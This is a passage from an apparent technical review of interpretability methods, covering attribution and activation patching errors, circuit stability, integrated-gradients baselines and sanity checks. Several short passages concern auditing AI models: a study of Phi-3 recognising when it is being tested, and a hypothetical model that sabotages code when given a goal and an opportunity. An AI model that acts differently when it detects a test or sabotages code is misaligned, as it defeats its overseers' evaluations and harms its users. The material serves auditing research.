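| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Across all heads, plain attribution patching had a median relative error of only 4% to 7%, and one correction reduced it to about 1%. So the estimate is fairly good for a typical head but much worse for the heads that matter most. For neurons measured just before their activation function, the median error was around 35%, and the correction reduced it to between 12% and 16%. For neurons measured just after the activation function, the error was 4% to 6%, and the correction barely changed it.

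The overshoot occurs in a real model, Pythia 410M, on the names task. One correction more than doubled the error, and five steps brought it only slightly below its original value.

The factual tasks are harder to explain. After five steps, errors still ranged from 32% to 64% across the five models tested. Integrated gradients gave almost the same errors on the three models where Zhang and Wang could run it, for example 40.6% against 40.7% on Gemma 2 2B. With small enough steps, both methods should converge on the result of activation patching. Since they agree with each other but still disagree with patching, coarse steps are probably not the main cause.

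### What the correction costs

With equal compute, five-step correction and integrated gradients performed equally well on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did slightly better on the other two. On the difficult Pythia task, the correction with 10 backward passes per head did slightly better than integrated gradients with 35. Zhang and Wang estimated that integrated gradients would take about 25 days per task on one GPU for Llama 3.1 8B. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours on models of this size.

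These comparisons leave out activation patching itself. Computing the exact effect of patching one head takes one forward pass, while estimating it with ten-step integrated gradients takes ten forward and ten backward passes. A method that treats each component separately can therefore take more compute than the patching it approximates.

The later paper by Zhang, Zheng and Wang confirms this with timings. In one test, a Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact patches, partly because the computer ran the patches in batches and the products one at a time. They also compared methods on the names task in Gemma 2 9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. Error here means the total error over all neurons divided by their total effect:

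| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates only | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Exact patches for 256 neurons, used to correct the rest | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact patches for every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Using second derivatives to correct the estimates for 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons. The second derivatives were accurate enough, since using exact patches for the neurons with the largest estimates gave nearly the same error.

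Zhang and Wang also describe a version that needs much less compute. It computes one product for all components changing together and then reads off each component's share. That share includes interactions, so for f(a, b) = ab, the share for a is 0.5 even though patching a alone has no effect. Because this version measures something different from single patching, a report should name the version it used.

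*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* proposes the method in the fifth row of the table. The researcher patches 64 neurons chosen from across the range of estimated effects, finds the median error, and adds it to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The researcher then uses the remaining 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. This works because errors on a single prompt tend to have the same sign. On three tasks, the method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same amount of time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

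The correction's accuracy depends on which neurons it is learned from. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang learned it from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error nearly doubled on two of the three tasks. An auditor who has patched only a shortlist therefore can't use the errors on that shortlist to correct the other estimates.

Corrections learned on some prompts can also carry over to others. On factual completion, they reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79% without any new patches. But on the names task, the same procedure increased that error by 52% for Qwen2.5 7B.

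### Using the reliability score

Zhang and Wang tested whether their score could find estimates that were more than 50% wrong, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia 410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 89% of them, but only 36% of all the components it flagged had errors that large. Out of 1,000 components, it would flag about 400, of which 144 would have errors that large, and miss another 18. The score did much better once they excluded the quarter of components whose activations changed least.

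Computing the score for a component also gives the one-step correction, because the score already contains the Hessian term. In practice, the score is useful for choosing which components need several steps or an exact patch.

A bad estimate can change which heads appear to matter in a circuit, as happened with a head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small that detects repeated names. Its true effect on the names task, measured by activation patching, was 0.765, which ranked it seventh of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

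With corrections for every head, the 20 highest-ranked heads matched the true top 20 exactly, while attribution patching had found 19 of them. On the years task, the method recovered an average of 83% of the true top five with five steps, up from 70%. The overall ranking hardly changed. Most of the improvement was among heads near the cutoff, where a change in rank can add a head to the circuit or remove it.

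### Reproducing an output exactly

A linear description of a language model can match the model's output to about 13 decimal places and still poorly predict what the model would do if something changed. Golden constructed such descriptions in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* for models including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

Golden's method writes each operation as the input multiplied by a factor that also depends on the input. For example, x² is x times x. At x = 3, freezing the first factor at 3 turns the function into 3x, which gives the correct output, 9. In a transformer, Golden freezes the attention weights, the scaling factors in normalization and the nonlinear part of each activation function at the values they took on one text. Everything left is then linear. The derivatives of this frozen model form what Golden calls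 the detached Jacobian, which has one matrix for each input token. Unlike the ordinary Jacobian, it reproduces the model's final output vector when you multiply each matrix by its token's vector and add the results.

For x² at x = 3, the frozen version has a slope of 3, while the true gradient is 6. If x rises to 3.1, the frozen version predicts 9.3, the gradient predicts 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. The frozen version reproduces the output at x = 3 exactly, but it is worse at predicting a small change because it leaves out the change in the frozen factor.

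An exact match at one input is easy to achieve. For any nonzero input vector and any output vector, many matrices turn the first into the second, and most of them have nothing to do with how the model works. There is more reason to think Golden's matrices explain the output than to think an arbitrary one does, since they come from the model's own weights and attention patterns. But the precision of the match can't show that they do. Golden states that the matrices are accurate only at the input where they were computed and would be very different at a nearby input.

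Golden offers two other kinds of evidence. First, a few directions account for most of what each matrix does, and for the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", those directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". Second, Golden took a matrix computed on "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the model's processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This is an intervention, so it tests more than the reconstruction does, but the paper gives only three examples. A matrix dominated by one direction would push almost any input towards "Bridge", much as adding a fixed vector would. Comparing the matrix with a fixed vector would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

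### When activation patching misleads

All the error figures for attribution patching use activation patching as the ground truth. But activation patching gives the true answer only for one specific experiment, in which a researcher replaces one component's value with its value from one other prompt and measures the effect on one number, and people usually want to know something broader.

Backup components are one reason the two can differ. Suppose head A adds 3 logits to the right answer, and a later head B adds nothing while A is working but adds 2.5 when A's contribution is missing. Patching A lowers the logit by only 0.5, but if the researcher holds B at its original value, the logit falls by the full 3. As with the redundant tokens, which number is right depends on what the researcher wants to know. A perfect gradient correction would converge on 0.5, the result of the ordinary patch.

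A patch can also create a state that the model never reaches on real text. If two activations always rise and fall together, changing only one produces a combination that the later layers have never processed. Those layers may respond strongly, and the response may have little to do with the model's usual behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, includes a check for this. It records a component's activations on ordinary inputs, then measures how far the patched activation lies from their average, allowing for how much the entries normally vary and how they vary together. If the distance exceeds 2 and the patch produces at least a tenth of the original difference in output, the library marks the result as suspect.

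A distance of 2 is unusual for a single number, but the typical distance for a normally distributed vector with 64 entries is about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every natural activation. It is safer to set the threshold using natural activations that the researcher left out of the original calculation. Even then, a patch can pass if each activation looks normal by itself but is strange in combination with the rest of the prompt.

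The choice of output number can hide an effect completely. Suppose the logits are 10 for "Paris", 4 for "Rome" and 11 for "Lyon", and a patch adds 2 to both "Paris" and "Rome". The model's answer changes from "Lyon" to "Paris", but a researcher who measures only the difference between "Paris" and "Rome" records no effect, because that difference is still 6. The choice also affects the accuracy of the gradient estimate. On one set of neurons, Zhang and Wang found an average error of 33% for the raw logit and 41% for the log probability.

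The other prompt matters just as much, because a patch tests whatever differs between the two prompts. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which studies models that pick up a rule from examples, uses two controls to narrow this down. One control patches the same heads from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. If the patch still restores the right answer, the heads must carry information that doesn't depend on those tokens. The other control patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the proposed circuit. The study attributes an effect to the circuit only if the original patch outperforms both controls.

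### Whether the same circuit turns up again

Calling a set of components a circuit means claiming that they perform a particular task, which is a stronger claim than a list of patching effects. If the claim is right, roughly the same components should be found on different examples of the task, and removing them should hurt performance on that task more than on others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both predictions on five models and six tasks, including addition, the names task and science questions.

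They used two fast scoring methods. EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the two prompts, and RelP replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total credit as it passes back from layer to layer. They kept the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples and defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process each token position separately), and again with the individual neurons inside those blocks.

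| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. On most tasks, removing the task's circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and type, so the circuit would pass the usual test of importance. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks that the model probably needs for almost any task. An auditor who removes a "deception circuit" and finds that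 the deception stops should also check whether the model can still do unrelated tasks, such as addition.

The neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks, except on the names task, where removing the circuit left accuracy unchanged. But few of the same neurons appeared from one example to the next, so we can learn little from a task's circuit about how the model handles any particular example.

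The scoring method also had a surprising effect on which components ended up in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For heads and blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone comparing circuits from two papers could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

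### How much the scores vary

Some of this instability exists even without gradients. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching effects for the connections in GPT-2 Small, one example at a time. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across examples was about half the average effect. With the plain gradient estimate, it was often larger than the average. More accurate gradients could remove this extra variation, but the variation in the exact effects would remain because it comes from the model itself. A connection may matter more on some prompts than on others.

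Méloux and colleagues then tested how this affects circuits. They resampled the original dataset with replacement 100 times and ran EAP-IG on each new dataset. The overlap between two of the resulting circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an overlap of 0.80.

Changing the settings could alter the circuit far more. On the years task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two combinations of settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only 3 in common. Yet each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of examples, so the researchers could not use this measure of success to decide which circuit to believe. Both may be partial descriptions of a larger mechanism.

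Some of the other comparisons are weaker evidence about circuits in general. On the names task in the same model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and failed to match the full model on at least 69% of examples, so it is unsurprising that they also differed from each other.

Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8, a threshold they present as tentative. Resampling would catch a circuit that depends on a few unusual prompts, but a method with a consistent bias could pass easily, since it would produce the same error on every resample.

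An incomplete circuit can still predict something useful. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They compared problems such as "44 + 22" and their sign-flipped versions, and took the top 1% of neurons as each model's circuit for arithmetic in digits. They then gave the models the same problems in words. Median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

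Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit did better in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 in Spanish and 0.47 in Italian, though with only 13 models the Italian result could have been chance. In addition, 12 of the 13 models were significantly more likely to solve an English problem when they relied more on the digit circuit. de Varda and colleagues repeated the test with activation patching and confirmed that the gradient approximation had not produced the link.

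The overlaps were small, averaging 0.15 for English, so most of the neurons in the two circuits were different. On Llama 3.1 8B, the team also compared the circuit with a much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token. In English, the circuit accounted for 11% of the variation in correctness, and uncertainty accounted for 12%. In Spanish, the figures were 5% and 20%. The circuit added some information that uncertainty lacked, but uncertainty is a better starting point for anyone who only wants to know which answers to distrust, and measuring it doesn't require a circuit.

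## Choosing the baseline against which influence is measured

An attribution score for an input depends on the baseline the input is compared with. Software often sets this baseline by default, and the person reading the heat map may never learn what it was. Two people using different baselines can correctly compute scores for the same model and input, yet disagree about which part of the input mattered. Someone who patches an activation, by contrast, has to choose its replacement, so they know what they are comparing it with.

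### Integrated gradients

In integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, the baseline appears in the formula. If x is the input, x′ the baseline and F the output, the score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for input i along that line, and the factor in front is how far input i moved.

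The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. When α rises by a tiny amount dα, each input moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, and the output changes by the sum of these movements, each multiplied by the gradient for that input. Adding up these changes along the whole line gives the total change in output, and each input's score is its contribution to that total.

Take f = x₁ × x₂ at the point (2, 1), where the output is 2. From the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (2α, α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.5 along the path, and x₁ moves by 2, so its score is 1. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and x₂ moves by 1, so its score is also 1. Other baselines give other scores:

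| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The model and the input are the same in every row. If x₁ is hours worked and x₂ is the hourly rate, the second row compares the actual pay with two unpaid hours, so the rate gets all the credit. The third row compares it with no work at the usual rate, so the hours get all the credit. The last row compares it with three unpaid hours, so the hours get negative credit because fewer were worked than in the baseline. Sign changes also happen in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which a zero baseline and a mean baseline could give most features opposite signs.

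### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Besides completeness and the sensitivity requirement described earlier, they proposed three. An input that the model ignores should get a score of zero. The scores for a weighted sum of two models should be the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Two models that give the same output for every input should get the same scores, even if their internal designs differ. The only methods that always satisfy these three axioms and completeness are those that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Among single paths, only the straight line also treats interchangeable inputs alike.

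The axioms hold for every baseline, so they give no reason to prefer one row of the table over another. Methods that average over several paths can also satisfy them. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective".

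Inputs the network ignores must score zero, but so may inputs that matter. With the baseline (2, 0), for example, x₁ scores zero even though setting it to 0 would make the output zero. Another axiom requires two networks with the same outputs to get the same scores, so input attributions can't show which of two internal mechanisms a network uses. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) presents this limit as the axiom's purpose, since without it the scores might carry information about the architecture.

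The earlier check that a path has enough sampled points relies on completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the sum of the scores within 5% of the true difference. This check does not test whether the baseline is suitable. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that researchers generally overlook the baseline and proposes judging an explanation by the gap between the sum of its scores and the quantity they should add up to. All four rows of the table have a gap of zero, so this measure cannot distinguish between them.

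### Finding an input that means "nothing"

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that contains no signal and produces an output near zero. For images, they use a black picture. For text, they replace each token's vector with zeros, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

A black baseline makes the influence of dark objects hard to detect. Each pixel's score is multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, its difference from the baseline, so a black pixel scores exactly zero however much the model relies on it. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) shows an example where the method misses the dark hull of a boat. A blurred baseline works badly when the photograph is also blurred, and a model trained on blurred copies of its images may still recognise the object in the baseline. A noisy baseline gives neighbouring pixels of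 the same object very different scores.

Zeros are harder to defend as a baseline for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens. The mask token is a sensible baseline for this model because it stands for missing information throughout training. A model that predicts one token after another has no such token and has never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients from a zero baseline perform poorly on language models. Near the zero end of the path, the scores mostly reflect attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention regardless of their content.

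*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses integrated gradients to find which parts of a prompt make Phi-3 models recognise that someone is testing them. The researchers told each model to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment", took the difference between the two logits, and averaged gradients over 50 steps from a baseline of zeros. The features they identified included multiple-choice structure and "sterile interrogative syntax". These are plausible triggers, but the scores compare a test question with a string of zeros, which is neither a test nor an ordinary request. If the zeros also replace the instruction to choose between the two words, part of the difference comes from the instruction itself. Comparing the test question with the same question in a customer's words would better show auditors what makes the model recognise a test.

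### When zero depends on the units

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed that a zero baseline can give different answers for effectively the same model. They trained a network on handwritten digits with black pixels stored as 0 and white pixels as 1. They then made a second network for the same images with every pixel lowered by 1, so that black was −1 and white was 0, and adjusted the first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks have identical weights, and they produce identical outputs and gradients on corresponding images.

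Suppose a white pixel has a weight of 3. The first network encodes white as 1, so the pixel contributes 3 × 1 = 3. The second encodes white as 0, so the pixel contributes 3 × 0 = 0, and the adjusted bias adds the missing 3. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore score the pixel 3 in the first network and 0 in the second. Gradient times input gives the same two scores, while the plain gradient is 3 in both networks. If the baseline is instead the darkest value in the data, integrated gradients score the pixel 3 in both networks, because the baseline shifts with the pixel values.

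Kindermans and colleagues then showed that the black baseline could also fail. They added a checkered pattern to every image, again adjusted the biases to compensate, and found the pattern in the heat map although it had no effect on the prediction. If they had added the same pattern to the baseline, the scores would have stayed the same, because the difference between input and baseline would not have changed. So a researcher should define a baseline by what it depicts and then work out its values, instead of assuming that zero means "nothing".

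One can add 5 to an activation inside a language model and correct the next layer's bias so that no output changes, but setting that activation to zero will then have a different effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to replace the activation with its average over a dataset, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. The average also shifts by 5, so replacing the activation with it has the same effect as before. But the average depends on the dataset, as does a Jacobian averaged over many texts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested a published circuit for the names task by replacing everything outside it with averages. The circuit's score kept rising as more prompts were included in the average, and it also changed when the replacements came from individual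 prompts instead.

### Averaging baselines or computing one

If no single baseline is right, one can use many. Expected gradients average integrated gradients over baselines drawn at random, usually from the training data. *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews such methods, says they give more stable results and cites a particle physics case where averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a zero baseline did.

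Averaging can hide disagreement between baselines, though. In the multiplication example, the baseline (2, 0) gives the inputs scores of 0 and 2, while (0, 1) gives them scores of 2 and 0. The average scores are 1 and 1, which suggests that the inputs matter equally, although neither baseline gave them equal scores. Averaging also takes more computation. With 100 baselines and 50 steps for each, it needs 5,000 forward and backward passes.

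With text, the baseline has to be the same length as the prompt being explained. *XU-RS* (2026) applies expected gradients to a language model that answers medical exam questions, to explain how uncertain the model is about an answer. The researchers use other exam questions as baselines and cut or pad each to the length of the original. They also measure any change this causes in the model's uncertainty about the baseline question, since otherwise some of the score could come from the padding.

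Random baselines may also resemble the input too closely. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains how a classifier detects tumours in tissue slides, points out that a random sample may come from the same class as the input slide, and that the dataset average is skewed towards the most common class. So for a slide with a tumour, the researchers take the baseline from slides without one. The scores then describe what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, which is probably what a pathologist wants to know.

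Choi and colleagues compute a separate baseline for each image by making the model "unlearn" that image. They take one small step in the weights that makes the model worse at classifying the image. Then they adjust the image, within a fixed distance of the original, until the unaltered model is about as unsure of the adjusted image as the altered model is of the original. The adjusted image is the baseline from which integrated gradients start.

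With a good baseline, the model should grow steadily more confident along the path to the input. Across six image classifiers, the rank correlation between position on the path and confidence was between 0.89 and 0.99 with the unlearned baseline of Choi and colleagues, and between 0.28 and 0.88 with a black image. The improvement is large, but they chose their baseline to lower the model's confidence, so the test favours it. Their method is also in tension with the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues, who warn against baselines made by a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture. Such a picture can score zero while still showing an object. Choi and colleagues present examples in which their baseline removes the relevant features, but users should inspect the baseline to confirm this. They tested only image classifiers, and an adjusted text prompt would be much harder to inspect.

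### Contrast prompts in language models

People who patch language models mostly avoid the search for "nothing". They compare a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, with a corrupted prompt that differs in some chosen respect. The corrupted prompt plays the part of the baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda give examples for the prompt "The Colosseum is in":

| Comparison | What patching can locate |
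|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | Where the model handles the landmark |
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Where it handles the language |
| "in the city of" against "in the country of" | Where it handles which fact to recall |

Patching measures only the effects of what differs between the two prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks about Joe Biden, patching won't find the components that establish that the answer should be a country. Researchers who publish a circuit therefore need to publish the prompts too. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for each of its tasks. In a number puzzle, for example, the corrupted version raises the target by 1 and shuffles the available numbers, and the researchers keep it only if the puzzle still has a solution.

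Some researchers have corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, if the noise is slightly too weak, the model still gives the right answer, so there is no difference to explain. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative evidence that some corruptions make the model behave abnormally, and it recommends replacing tokens with similar ones instead of adding noise. The paper covers models of up to 6 billion parameters.

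Outside designed tasks, a good contrast is hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for contrasts in model outputs by trying to pair the first wrong token in each failure on a realistic benchmark with an alternative that would have put the model back on course. They found a clean pair for 41% of failures in mathematics but only 17% in long agentic tasks, where the prompts averaged about 12,000 tokens. Some of the remaining failures had several plausible points of failure, or none. This strict standard kept the comparisons meaningful, but it limited the findings to the failures that were easiest to isolate.

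### Swapping the two prompts

Researchers can patch activations in either direction. In noising, they run the clean prompt and insert an activation from the corrupted one, to test whether the clean activation it replaces is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt and insert a clean activation, to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

The two directions can give opposite answers. Let the clean values in the multiplication example be (2, 1) and the corrupted values (0, 0):

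| Method | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, with the gradient at the clean values | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Denoising, with the gradient at the corrupted values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients between the two | 1 | 1 | 2 |

For this function, exact patching gives the same results as the gradient in the first two rows, so the disagreement isn't due to approximation error. Removing either input destroys the output, and restoring only one doesn't recover it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate. In an OR gate, where either component is enough, noising finds neither component and denoising finds both.

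Denoising can also give a late component too much credit. Suppose an early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough to bring back "Prize", but that value already reflects the head's output, so it would be wrong to conclude that the neuron produces "Prize" alone.

Gradient estimates may also be more reliable in one direction than the other, so accuracy measured in one direction can't be assumed to hold in the other. In *AtP*, Kramár and colleagues take the gradient at the clean prompt and estimate the effects of noising. When they evaluated their repaired method by denoising on the names task, its ranking was noticeably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

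Models that score other models' answers are trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and *reward-lens* uses these pairs as contrasts for patching in both directions. But a preferred answer may differ from a rejected one in length, tone and accuracy at once, and patching can't separate the effects of these differences without further pairs whose answers differ in only one respect.

### The impossibility theorem

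Even with a well-chosen baseline, integrated gradients can be useless for answering some questions, such as whether a slightly higher income would help a loan applicant or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large class of methods, including integrated gradients, can't reliably answer such questions.

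The theorem covers methods that are complete, as defined above, and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages over combinations of features, satisfy both conditions.

There are two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline reaches outside the range in question. Second, the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour within that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

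Three models with one input show how the proof works. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0, so by completeness the score is f(1) − f(0):

| Model | Near x = 1 | f(0) | f(1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: f = x | Rises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: f = 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | Falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: f = 9x − 4 up to 0.5, then x | Rises | −4 | 1 | 5 |

Models A and B have the same score, but raising x helps in one and hurts in the other. Models A and C behave identically near the input but have different scores. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both, so no rule for reading the scores can beat guessing across all possible models. If a rule has at least a 70% chance of flagging any model that responds to a feature, it also has about a 70% chance or more of flagging some models that don't.

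This is a worst case, and trained networks might not reach it. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, using ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. A baseline of all zeros usually did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data but no better than chance on images. The image tests measured the effects of single pixels, which may be too small for any method to detect, so the tabular results are more informative.

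The theorem limits what someone can infer about a model's behaviour near an input from a complete and linear score alone. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Model A's score is still correct about how the output differs between 0 and 1. The limit also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, as long as the question concerns a small enough change. However, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) derives impossibility results for gradients too, many of which apply to any explanation computed from them.

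Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then testing it directly by running the model on different inputs. Suppose the question is whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five evaluations at random points would detect such an effect in a single feature more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Ten features that vary together require about 20,000 evaluations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Testing every combination of words in a long prompt this way is therefore infeasible, but someone who only wants to know whether one sentence changed the answer can delete it and run the model again.

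### A goal needs an alternative too

"The goal contributed to this answer" is also a comparison, and its meaning is indefinite until someone specifies the case being compared against. Suppose a model sabotages code only when it has both a goal and an opportunity, and the logit for sabotage is the strength of the goal times the size of the opportunity. With a goal of 2 and an opportunity of 1, as in the multiplication example, the logit is 2. The goal accounts for all of that logit if the baseline has the same opportunity but no goal, and for none of it if the baseline has the same goal but no opportunity.

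An auditor might compare a prompt that invites sabotage with a harmless one. If the model has the goal of sabotage on both prompts, the goal drops out of the difference, just as "the answer is a country" drops out when a prompt about Merkel is compared with one about Biden. Patching will then find the components that recognise the opportunity for sabotage, and the auditor may mistake them for the goal or conclude that the model has no such goal.

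There are several ways to set up the first comparison, and they remove different things:

- A version of the model from before the suspect training lacks whatever that training added, including vocabulary and skills unrelated to the goal.
- Removing a direction from the activations takes out whatever that direction encodes, which may be the topic of sabotage and not the aim.
- A prompt that gives the model a different goal tests a goal that came from the prompt. A goal that came from training may persist underneath.

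The control model in the credit-card case wasn't trained in cheating, so comparing the two models can't show whether they differ because one has a goal of cheating or because it only learned the vocabulary of cheating. Distinguishing these explanations would require a control that had learned as much about cheating but had no tendency to cheat.

### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state the baseline or treat their result as the one true attribution. I think that is a little too lenient, because someone can openly report a baseline of zeros to which the model's response is meaningless. Disclosure does at least let a reader notice the problem. For the claim that a phrase makes a model suspect a test, it might look like this, with invented numbers:

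| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output measured | Logit of "Evaluation" minus logit of "Deployment" at the last token |
| Baseline and what it represents | The same question in a customer's words, standing for ordinary use |
| How the prompts were aligned | Four padding tokens added to the baseline, which changed its output by 0.1 |
| Output at each end | 3.1 on the test question, −0.4 on the baseline |
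| Path and arithmetic check | Straight line, 50 steps, with scores adding up to 3.4 of the 3.5 difference |
| Direct test | Deleting "Question 14" from the test question lowers the output by 1.2 |
| Second baseline | "Question 14" ranks first against the customer's wording and eleventh against zeros |

If the researchers also patch activations, they should report the direction of the patch and the prompt on which they took the gradient. The two rankings in the last row don't conflict, because they come from different comparisons. But if a report gave only the first ranking, readers could assume that the phrase ranks highest in every comparison.

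## Testing the method on random models and planted answers

An attribution can start from a sensible baseline, add up correctly and highlight the part of a photograph that a person would point to, yet have almost nothing to do with what the model learned. For example, a method that mostly traces outlines will look right on any photograph of a bird, whichever network is used. Researchers can catch this by running the method on a network that has learned nothing, where the result should change, or on a network in which they have planted the right answer.

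### Randomising weights and shuffling labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed one test that destroys a network's weights and another that destroys the meaning of its labels. The weight test has four steps:

1. Compute a heat map for an image from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
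3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and carry on until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by ranking the pixels by score and correlating the two rankings.

They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest intact. A linear model shows why randomising weights is a useful test. The gradient of 2x₁ − 3x₂ is (2, −3), which are the model's weights, so changing the weights changes the gradient. If a method's map stays the same when the weights are randomised, the map can't be used to learn what the weights do.

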